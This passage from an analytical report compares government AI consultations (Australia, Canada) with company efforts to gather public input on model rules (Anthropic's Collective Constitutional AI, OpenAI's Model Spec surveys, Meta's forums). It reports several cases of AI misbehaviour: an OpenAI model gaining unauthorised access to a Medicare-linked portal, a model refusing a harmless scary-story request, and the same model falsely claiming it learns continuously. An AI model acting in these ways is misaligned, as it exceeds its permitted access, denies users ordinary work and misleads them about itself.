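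Aaronson and Moreno's verdict is too harsh on Australia, at least for 2024, when the government made modest changes that the public could trace to the comments. According to the government's interim response, many submissions urged it to create a permanent advisory body on AI. It set up a temporary expert group instead and wrote that a permanent body "may be considered in future". Aaronson and Moreno themselves trace the expert group to the comments. Businesses had also complained that the many competing principles for responsible AI were hard to navigate, so the government promised a single voluntary safety standard.

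### What happened to the three policies

Neither the American report nor the Colombian roadmap was a binding rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which NTIA had written its report, but his administration's AI plan that July still encouraged open models. Colombia adopted a broader national AI policy in February 2025.

Australia's policy has changed direction twice. In 2023 most submissions agreed that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. In 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, said in a statement from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources that the government had "heard loud and clear" that Australians wanted stronger guardrails for higher-risk AI. Later that year the government proposed mandatory guardrails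 and said its consultations had shown that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose".

Henry Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes the proposal as a set of basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency for companies that provide or use AI in high-impact settings. A bank that used AI to assess loans would have been an obvious candidate for these duties.

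In May 2025 Tim Ayres replaced Husic. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, urged it to pause work on the guardrails and to pass new AI laws only as a "last resort". The National AI Plan of December 2025 left the guardrails out. IAPP quotes the plan's promise that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a "major reversal".

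The plan was close to what industry groups had asked for in 2023, but the consultation probably did not cause this, because the government had first drawn the opposite conclusion from the same submissions. The new minister and the commission's advice explain the timing better. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*, also point out that the government abandoned the guardrails around the time Trump returned to office. Fraser complains that the government gave almost no explanation and did not acknowledge contradicting its earlier position.

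The government also dropped the planned permanent advisory body. Information Age, a magazine for Australian technology workers, reports that the government funded it in the 2024 budget, received 275 applications and had picked 12 nominees by February 2025. The nominees then heard nothing for six months. In August an adviser to Ayres allowed officials to tell the nominees, but not the other applicants, that the body would not go ahead. The selection had cost A$188,337. The officials' talking points gave the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" as the reason.

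On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards after all. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), a new law will require companies with the most advanced models to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties.

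A security breach explains the announced standards much better than the 2023 consultation does. OpenAI had reported that one of its models gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government ordered a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The consultation may still have helped, because officials had already considered outside testing and the reporting of security weaknesses when they drew up options after it. But the standards apply to the companies behind frontier models, so they do little for someone whose bank uses an ordinary scoring program to refuse her a loan.

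### Canada's 64,600 answers

Aaronson and Moreno left Canada out of their comparison because its government did not publish the comments it received. The government has since held a much larger consultation and released the data. From 1 to 31 October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry, asked 26 questions about a new AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 participants and 64,600 answers, and 83 percent of participants said they were responding as individuals.

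Getting more responses did not produce a balanced sample. ISED's website lists 35 percent of participants as coming from information technology, but that is a share of only the 1,860 who named a sector. It amounts to 645 people, or under 6 percent of everyone who took part. Of the roughly 3,100 who gave a location, 7.6 percent were in Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live.

The ministry used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers by theme and sentiment, and human reviewers checked and refined the results. It says this was months faster than traditional methods. According to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, the reviewers wanted the system to categorise at least 90 percent of responses correctly, but the ministry did not explain how it measured success. If the system only just met that standard, it miscategorised about 6,500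 answers. The models also wrote some of the official summary. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes the ministry as saying it paraphrased some of their output and took some directly.

The summary does not include the number of people who held each view, so BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, searched the published answers for keywords. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and about harms in 34.6 percent. The measure is crude because someone who thinks privacy rules are too strict uses the same words as someone who wants stricter ones. Still, outsiders could run this check only because the answers were published.

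Civil society groups objected to the process from the start. ICLMG says in *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* that more than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter against it, and complains that the survey questions put economic benefits ahead of harms. The letter asked for three more months and a more representative task force of expert advisers, but the public got no extension. Law professor Teresa Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the task force was supposed to report within about a month, but its reports did not appear until February. The critics then ran their own consultation until March 2026.

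ISED published *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in June 2026, and the minister writes in it that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions". Some measures match the summary of what people wanted. Respondents asked for risk-based certification and for AI education through libraries, and the strategy promises a certification programme for trustworthy AI products and a role for libraries in teaching people about AI. But creators wanted AI companies to obtain their consent and pay them, and the strategy's main action for creators is a C$50 million programme to help them use AI "on their own terms". Respondents also called for strict liability laws, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless, but the strategy's safety actions do not include one.

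Even the matches may not have come from the public, because the government chose the consultation's eight themes, including public trust and skills, and the task force advised on the same themes. Without an earlier draft to compare, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the certification programme came from the public, the experts or the officials.

### The five questions in the open calls

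Organisations and people who already followed AI policy were the most likely to hear about these calls and answer in time. Australia's town hall and Canada's online survey reached a somewhat wider group, but neither government tried to recruit a representative sample.

Australia's decision was the most open, because officials asked whether the country needed new rules before proposing any. Colombia had nearly made its decision when it called for comments. Canada's minister had planned to publish the strategy by the end of 2025, two months after comments closed, but the delay until June gave officials more time to use the comments.

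After Australia's call for comment, businesses there were promised a single voluntary standard. A proposal that would have protected Australians who face automated decisions was soon dropped. No change to the Colombian or American document can be traced to a particular comment.

The Australian government gave the fullest reasons, but mainly when it agreed with commenters. It explained much less when it changed its position.

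No commenter had an obvious legal remedy for being ignored. Australians could do little except complain when their government dropped the guardrails, whereas Kenyans could have argued that such a step was a policy decision covered by Article 10. Australia's two and a half years of consultation had ended without a binding rule, but the government promised one about two months after it ordered the review of the Medicare breach.

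## Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI

AI companies write their own rules for how their chatbots should behave, and they generally have no duty to consult anyone. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to draft such rules and trained an experimental model on the result. It later added one of the participants' ideas to the rules for its commercial models. When Anthropic replaced those rules in January 2026, it asked experts for feedback, but there is no sign that it asked the public.

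### How a written constitution shapes a model

Anthropic's "constitution" is its model rules, the document in which a developer states how its AI should behave. In 2023 it was a list of 58 principles that staff had compiled, partly from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One principle was to choose the response that is "least threatening or aggressive".

Anthropic uses the principles to produce training data, and the chatbot doesn't look them up when it answers a question. Suppose someone asks how to get back at a neighbour whose dog barks all night. The model writes two answers, one suggesting a noise complaint and the other suggesting letting the dog out onto the road. A second language model, the grader, receives both answers and one principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Anthropic uses many of these choices to train another model to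 score answers, then trains the chatbot by rewarding answers that score highly.

In an older method, individual crowdworkers made these choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than crowdworkers' individual choices. Outsiders can also write principles themselves, which interested the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), the organisation that ran the experiment with Anthropic.

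### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

For the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, though not by race, which its tools did not cover. Participants also had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In trials without this screening, people had sent in spam and off-topic remarks.

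The sample is probably more representative of Americans who were already following AI than of Americans in general. The researchers assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but many people who have heard of a product haven't read about it or discussed it lately.

Participants used Polis, an online consultation program that several governments, including Taiwan's, have tried. It showed them one-line statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and they voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". After 30 votes, they could add statements for others to vote on, but they could not discuss the statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators kept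 275 statements.

#### Agreement across groups

Polis then grouped participants by how they had voted. It placed them on a two-dimensional map based on the main differences in their votes, so that people with similar votes were close together, and divided the map using a standard clustering method. This produced two groups, one almost twice as large as the other. The groups are based only on votes, so they don't necessarily correspond to political parties or demographic groups.

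For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed, then multiplied the two shares to get a score they call "group-aware consensus". The score ranges from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everybody in both groups agrees. The table shows the score for two invented statements, with two-thirds of participants in group A.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants who agree | Score |
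|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |
| Second statement | 95% | 30% | 73% | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 |

The second statement would win an ordinary vote, but the first scores higher because multiplication heavily penalises low support in either group. A "Pass" lowers the score as much as a "Disagree", so a statement can fail because people are unsure about it.

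Neither of these statements would have got into the constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723. To reach it, a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent in each. The researchers arrived at this cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They matched the number because they knew the training method worked with a document of about that size.

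The cut-off was given to three decimal places, but there were too few votes to support that precision. Even if all the votes had gone to the 275 remaining statements, each would have received about 140 on average, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group. An agreement rate of 85 percent based on 50 votes has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so some statements probably met or missed the cut-off by chance.

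Finally, three researchers merged statements that made similar points and reworded them as instructions for the grader. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles.

### What changed in the model

Vrydagh had to infer what Brussels would have planned without its panel, but Huang and colleagues could train a model without the public's constitution for comparison. They trained two small models with the same data and settings, one using the public's constitution and the other using Anthropic's.

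About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, showing all sides of an issue and being accessible to disabled people. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often listed behaviour to avoid.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
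| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from people's comparisons | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Stereotype bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The public's rules did not make the model less capable. The bias test uses questions that lack the information needed to answer them, and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post from October 2023, reports that the improvement on this test was especially large for disability and physical appearance.

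People who chatted with both models also compared how harmful they were. The models' scores were 22 points apart, which on this kind of scale means one model won about 53 of every 100 comparisons. The paper calls the measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

Both models' answers to US opinion surveys were slightly closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'. The public's model matched every political group slightly less closely than the other model did, probably because it more often declined to give opinions. But it was more likely to answer factual questions whose answers some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model said it had no view.

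Some principles had effects that participants probably did not intend. The public's constitution favours the "least scary" response, and the model trained on it refused a user's request for a scary story. Another principle favours signs of "learning from mistakes and improvement". When someone asked the same model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and said it was designed to improve continuously. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution answered more accurately that conversations did not change what it knew.

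The comparison shows that the document made a difference, but it can't fully separate the effect of the public's values from that of the document's style. The researchers had removed duplicates from the public's constitution, while Anthropic's used the word "harmless" six times, and this difference in repetition alone could affect training. Anthropic also used the same practice questions for both models, though some of the public's principles had little to do with them, and called this "likely a mistake". The researchers didn't directly test whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write constitutions for this method, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific constitution.

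### The decisions Anthropic and its partner kept

The instructions told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". But Anthropic and CIP made most of the decisions that determined how large that part would be:

- **The question.** People could propose how a chatbot should behave, but not whether Anthropic should release it or what data the company should collect.
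- **The sample.** The team considered recruiting through social media or through groups such as Black in AI. It settled on a sample of US adults, partly because several members knew the country well.
- **Moderation.** CIP alone decided which statements to remove, using criteria agreed in advance. It took out "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution could not give the model any means of reporting.
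- **Wording and weight.** Researchers chose the cut-off and merged the statements. An idea that many people had submitted counted no more than one that a single person had.
- **Training.** Early versions of both models answered "hey" with an apology for being harmful. Researchers fixed this by reducing the weight of the data about harmlessness.
- **Deployment.** Anthropic made no commitment to use the public's constitution in a product.

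Anthropic listed many of these choices itself, and somebody has to make them in any such process. For example, it is hard to train a model on a statement like "AI should be an ordained minister". But a participant whose statement was removed could not appeal, and the people who removed it worked for the organisers.

### Too much agreement

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the experiment as a step toward more democratic AI, but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because the scoring gave the smaller of the two groups something close to a veto. But this protection covers only groups that the software detects. Blind people would be a small share of both groups, so a statement that made chatbots harder for them to use could still pass easily if sighted participants liked it.

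The high threshold also removed the questions on which people disagreed. The organisers had included one statement putting the common good before individual rights and another putting individual liberty before collective welfare, and neither passed. A chatbot still has to answer someone who asks whether the city should ban cars from the street where he runs a shop, and if the constitution doesn't cover the question, the company's other training choices will shape the answer. The constitution did include instructions for the grader to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable", which nearly everyone can agree to because they rule out so little.

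Huang and colleagues are more optimistic. They measured how divided the votes on each statement were, from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split), and the median was 0.25. They suggest that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides". But they concede that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. They recommend showing participants examples of what a model would do and letting them discuss the principles. If participants had seen the ghost story, they might have reworded "least scary".

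The researchers also acknowledge that their sample was small and entirely American. They did not ask people how to settle conflicts between principles, so the model had to. For instance, one principle favours going along with users' questions "without filter", while another forbids advice on breaking the law. The researchers warn, too, that work like theirs could distract from public input into how AI companies are run.

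### One principle in 2024

Anthropic did use some of the public's work. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which describes the models the company launched in March 2024, says it added a principle from the experiment, that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023.

The principle on disability is one of the best-documented cases of public influence on an AI rule. None of the organisers' 21 opening statements mentioned disability. Participants submitted three statements about it, which researchers merged into one principle, and that principle went into the constitution of a commercial product. Anthropic's own list had not focused specifically on accessibility, and the company credits the public process for the addition.

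It was also just one of 75 principles. The public's wish for balance and objectivity had been at least as prominent, and the model card does not explain why Anthropic adopted only the principle about disability. Anthropic had seen the results on bias before it chose, so it may have picked that principle because it had done well in a test.

### The constitution of January 2026

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) has since replaced the list of principles. In its more than 80 pages, Anthropic explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants and mostly asks Claude to use judgement. Claude now uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible responses.

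Anthropic said in its announcement that it had sought feedback from "various external experts" and from earlier Claude models. The acknowledgements list 16 outside commenters, including AI researchers, legal scholars and Catholic clergy. According to the acknowledgements, Claude models also supplied first-draft text in many cases, a more direct role in the drafting than any member of the public is known to have had. Neither the announcement nor the acknowledgements mention the 2023 experiment. Three researchers from that experiment are among the colleagues thanked for feedback, so some of its lessons may have carried over informally.

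In at least one respect, the 2026 constitution resembles what the public asked for in 2023. The public wanted balance, and in the constitution Anthropic asks Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth. But Anthropic sells to people of every political persuasion and has its own reasons to want balance, so the resemblance is weak evidence of public influence.

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of the document, discussed its legitimacy in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself, not Anthropic. He said that "a very small number of people" write such documents and described the company's decisions about them as "pretty informal". He thought direct public input could help, but said that anyone who wants these documents to reflect the democratic will should look to elected governments before "something like a focus group". He added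 that even American democracy would not be enough, because the models affect people worldwide.

Carlsmith has a point, since a thousand people recruited by a survey company have no authority to speak for anyone else, and voters can't remove them. But elected governments have so far written few rules about a chatbot's values, so for now a company that rejects the focus group mostly leaves those choices to its own staff. The two approaches are also compatible, because a legislature could require developers to consult the public on their model rules and publish a response, as California requires of its agencies.

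The new format would make the experiment harder to repeat, because people can't vote on an 80-page argument as easily as on one-line statements. They could still vote on cases, such as whether Claude should help a tenant write an angry letter that exaggerates her landlord's faults. Carlsmith wants much more public debate about hypothetical cases, with comparisons of what different companies' models would do.

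#### Consultation since then

*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (Anthropic, May 2026) reported discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes that these "might inform" the constitution and plans to talk to lawyers, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next. One session led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. With the reminder available, Claude misbehaved less often on several internal tests. So invited guests have influenced Anthropic's research, though they are not a sample of Claude's users.

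Anthropic has also asked a far larger group the much broader question of what they want from AI. According to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries answered, and many said they wanted more time for life outside work. The report's foreword uses their answers to illustrate the benefits of AI. Hopes like these are hard to turn into rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic has not linked them to any change in the constitution.

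In late November 2026, the opening of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* on the company's website was almost the same as in January. Anthropic has promised to keep revising the document but has not announced a public process for doing so.

*Examining Constitutional AI*, an outside critique by Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, questions what calling the document a constitution implies and recommends that Anthropic cite the UN's principles on business and human rights and other human rights law. Outsiders could then check the company against a standard it had not written and could not revise.

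### The five questions about Anthropic's experiment

The 2023 participants were more representative of the public than the people who answered any of the open government calls, because the organisers recruited them instead of waiting for volunteers. But the screening left out people who had not been following AI, and nobody outside the United States took part. Since then, Anthropic has mainly consulted experts and community leaders about Claude's values.

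Participants could influence the rules for the experimental model, within the format the researchers had chosen. Anthropic later decided on its own whether to change Claude itself.

Claude 3 gained a principle meant to benefit disabled people, and Anthropic says this principle reduced stereotyping. It is unclear whether it still has any effect under the 2026 constitution.

Anthropic published the votes, the code, examples of rejected statements and an unusually frank list of its mistakes. This lets outsiders check how a statement became a principle, which is more than Canada's AI consultation allowed. The published material doesn't let them check why Anthropic took 74 of the 75 principles no further.

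Participants had no remedy if Anthropic ignored them. The "legitimate expectation" that helped campaigners in the British nuclear power case covers promises by public bodies, not companies. Someone who dislikes Claude's rules can switch to another chatbot, although Carlsmith counts only three or four leading companies.

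## OpenAI's Model Spec surveys and Meta's Community Forums

OpenAI and Meta have both asked people in several countries how AI should behave, whereas Anthropic's 2023 experiment was limited to Americans. In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people rank chatbot answers and then reworded parts of its Model Spec. Meta and Stanford University brought 2,432 people together for two rounds of guided discussion, but the discussions led to no known change in Meta's products or policies.

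OpenAI began by offering others ten grants of $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, as described in its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applicants. The grants funded ideas and prototypes, and OpenAI did not intend the results to bind it.

In May 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should follow instructions, handle conflicting ones and stay within safety limits. This gave the public a text to react to. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that by February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The main study followed that August.

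### From rankings to proposed rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. All participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

Participants judged chatbot answers and did not read the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, which OpenAI chose because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For instance, one user asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their ranking. They also rated criteria for a good answer, such as whether it should take a clear side, from −10 to 10, and could add their own.

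OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is a weaker endorsement of the Model Spec than it sounds. Many of the rules are loose enough to support several rankings, so the figure partly measures how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted them. OpenAI had also trained the model on data about human preferences, which may have shifted its rankings toward what people like, regardless of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges both problems.

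The researchers turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher caught things that the automated method missed, such as participants' wish for chatbots to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one person couldn't read the explanations of a million participants.

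OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that a single conversation would not reveal. Participants did not see the final proposals, so someone who had ranked a blunt answer first never learned what rule the researchers had inferred from that choice.

### What changed in the text

The table compares two rules in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* with the same rules in the October 2025 version.

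| Rule | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | Allows "general persuasive political content", including content for or against a particular politician, party or campaign | Allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever its topic or subject |
| Hateful content | Allows references to hateful content in critical or educational contexts | Adds that these should be "from an objective point of view", and gives an example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people |

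OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's results, attributes the first change to the study. The change makes the rule easier to apply, because the model only has to consider who the content is for. But it is hard to think of a request that the April wording prohibited and the October wording allows. Both versions use the same example of a permitted request, a speech arguing for a candidate, and both forbid exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group.

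The conversion therapy example probably came from the study too. Participants had disagreed with the model's rankings about criticism of pseudoscience, and a note beside the example says that pseudoscientific practices can be critiqued. The phrase about an objective point of view may instead have come from a more general edit, since OpenAI also added it to the rule on extremist content.

OpenAI also changed many other parts of the Model Spec between April and October. In the April version, the model was supposed to refuse outright when a user wanted a letter that played on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In the October version, it was supposed to refuse but offer to draft a letter that did not target him. A change in how OpenAI trained models to handle risky requests, made between the two versions, explains this kind of edit better than the survey does.

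#### What OpenAI turned down

Two other requests would have changed what the chatbot does, and OpenAI accepted neither. OwnYourAI reports that many participants favoured allowing more political content tailored to individuals. OpenAI rejected this because someone could use it to target people on a large scale.

If a woman asks for help writing to her brother about a school tax and mentions his two young children, most people would find the request harmless. But a campaign could send the same request a million times, each with a different voter's details. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had no reason to consider the campaign. OpenAI's refusal is therefore defensible, although participants never got to hear the objection and say whether it changed their minds.

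A large share of participants also supported letting consenting adults generate erotica. OwnYourAI reports that OpenAI deferred this until it had done more research and product work on safeguards. The April version of the Model Spec already mentioned that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out. The October version repeated this and still barred erotica except in contexts such as science, news and art.

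The rules on political targeting and erotica were both at the "platform" level in April, so users could not override them. OpenAI wrote that it was less likely to adopt public proposals about rules higher in its hierarchy. There are good safety reasons for that, but it limits the public's influence where people need it most. Someone who dislikes a default, such as the chatbot's tone, can tell the chatbot to behave differently, but her only option with a platform rule is to persuade OpenAI to change it.

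### The 2026 round

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that concentrated on people's reasons. It collects about 15,000 of the criteria from the 2025 study, covering 986 requests. Many of the criteria conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary, while another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. The researchers published the full set and a shorter one that keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request. They concede that the shorter set often reflects the dominant views among participants.

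In the full set, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants rated criteria that OpenAI had prepared, but they never saw the ones other participants wrote. If a participant wrote a criterion and rated it 10, the maximum, its weight would be 10 × 1 = 10. If 16 people gave one of OpenAI's criteria an average of 6, its weight would be 6 × 2 = 12. An unusual idea could not gain support from other participants, as it could in Anthropic's experiment, where they voted on one another's statements.

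The researchers then recruited 982 people to test the criteria on new answers. Of these, 685 had taken part before and 297, from 31 countries, were new. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the group's overall ordering on about three-quarters of pairs. The criteria therefore predict the group's preferences better than individual members' preferences, which is a reason for caution about any single set of rules for everybody.

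Hitzig and colleagues offer the data as a way to examine disagreements and compare models, rather than as a set of amendments to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, anyone at the company can propose an amendment, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several regular sources of changes, along with internal testing, safety policy and new products. The summary of the August update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) covers teenagers' relationships with chatbots and how models should handle false premises, among other things, but does not mention a public survey.

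### Meta's deliberative polls

Most of OpenAI's participants had probably never thought about tailored political messages before ranking an answer about one. Deliberative polling is meant to correct for this. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised the method in the late 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had time and good information.

A deliberative poll has five steps:

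1. Researchers recruit a sample that resembles the population and survey its members' opinions.
2. Participants receive briefing materials that set out the main proposals, with arguments for and against each.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for experts.
4. Experts with different views answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. Participants fill in the same survey again, in private.

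Participants don't have to reach agreement. The results are their final opinions and how much those opinions changed, so the organisers can see which arguments people found persuasive after hearing the other side.

Meta held a Community Forum on bullying with Stanford in 2022 and its first on generative AI in October 2023. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, helped run the 2023 forum. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) published the results the following April in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*.

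The news story *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that 49.8 percent of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact before the forum, and more than half did afterwards. A handful of people changing their minds could have pushed the share past half.

The more useful results were about what chatbots should be allowed to do. Most participants accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers and could seem human, as long as users knew about it.

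In October 2024, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering their questions. The 887 participants, from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, discussed how agents should offer "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Participants again supported letting agents remember conversations if users had information and control, and they preferred agents adapted to their own culture or region over standard ones.

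#### What Meta did with the results

Meta says on its website that it works with teams across the company to "inform product and policy decisions" with the findings, and that the forums often deal with long-term questions. A company representative told Democracy Technologies, a publication about digital participation, that "the commitment is very real", although Meta was still working out how best to use such input.

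These statements describe a process but don't identify any feature Meta altered or proposal it rejected because of what participants concluded. The forums may well have influenced Meta's designers. But Meta had its own commercial reasons to build chatbots that remember conversations, so releasing such a feature would be weak evidence of the forums' influence. A better test would be whether Meta gave up something it wanted but participants opposed, such as a human-like chatbot that does not tell users it is software.

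### Rankings and discussion compared

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, October 2023 | Meta, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 | 1,545 | 887 |
| Countries | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| What people did | Ranked answers alone and explained why | Discussed proposals on chatbots | Discussed proposals on AI agents |
| What the company received | Rankings, reasons and criteria for particular answers | Opinions before and after discussion | Opinions before and after discussion |
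| Known change to the company's rules | Some rewording | None | None |

OpenAI's design helps researchers revise specific rules. If participants keep preferring an answer that the Model Spec appears to forbid, a researcher can find the sentence responsible and redraft it. The design also shows participants what a principle means in practice, which Anthropic's participants had to imagine when they voted for the "least scary" response. But OpenAI's participants ranked the answers on their own, without hearing from anyone who disagreed or considering how one rule affects another.

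Meta's participants had that opportunity, so a company has more reason to trust that they would keep their opinions after hearing objections. But their opinions are further from a rule. Suppose most people agree that a chatbot may remember conversations if it informs its users. Someone at Meta still has to decide whether a sentence in the settings menu is enough, or whether the chatbot must ask before it stores a remark about a user's pregnancy. Both would technically satisfy the participants' condition, and the second would probably leave Meta with less data.

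A developer could combine the two designs by using rankings to find disputed rules, then having a representative group discuss a few of them. For the rule on tailored political messages, participants could have read the request from the woman writing to her brother alongside the campaign's million requests, questioned an expert on election manipulation, and voted on two or three possible wordings. They might have agreed with OpenAI, or they might have found a compromise, such as allowing messages to a family member but not to a list of voters.

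### Legitimacy without power

Critics of company consultations call them "participation-washing", because they can make a decision look democratic while leaving the company in full control. Arnstein had made much the same complaint. It applies to OpenAI's and Meta's exercises because the companies chose the topics and can cite public involvement whether or not it changed anything.

Some of the language around the projects invites the criticism. In its March 2026 article, OpenAI describes public feedback mechanisms as helping to "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That is a big claim for a survey whose best-documented result is a clearer sentence about political speeches. OpenAI was more modest in 2025, when it wrote that increasing legitimacy was one of its key goals but that such an automated process might not provide enough of it.

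Stanford's involvement makes it harder to dismiss Meta's forums as publicity, because the university publishes the full results. But Stanford can't make Meta act on them. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, sets out the principle that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss it and understand "the reasons for its adoption". Meta's participants had that discussion, but Meta has not explained to them which policies it adopted afterwards, or why.

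#### The case for company consultations

Developers can reply that most of their users get nothing better from governments. A Kenyan who uses ChatGPT can't vote in US elections, and California's privacy agency had no duty to ask her about its rules. OpenAI and Meta could include people in Kenya, Brazil and India in the same exercises as Americans. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says that Meta publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them.

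Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI published new wording within about two months of announcing its results, while California took two and a half years to finish its rules on automated decisions.

Both advantages are real, but international coverage is limited. Outside the United States, OpenAI's study averaged about 37 participants per country, all of whom could read English. A group that size is large enough to reveal an objection nobody at OpenAI had thought of, but far too small to establish what Kenyans or Indians want. Meta's forums had larger national groups, averaging 386 people per country in 2023 and 177 in 2024, but covered fewer countries.

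OpenAI can adopt a popular change in two months through internal review, but that speed is worth less because the company can remove the change just as fast through the same review, without notice or comment. By contrast, Californians would have another chance to comment before the agency repealed a privacy rule.

#### How much authority the companies handed over

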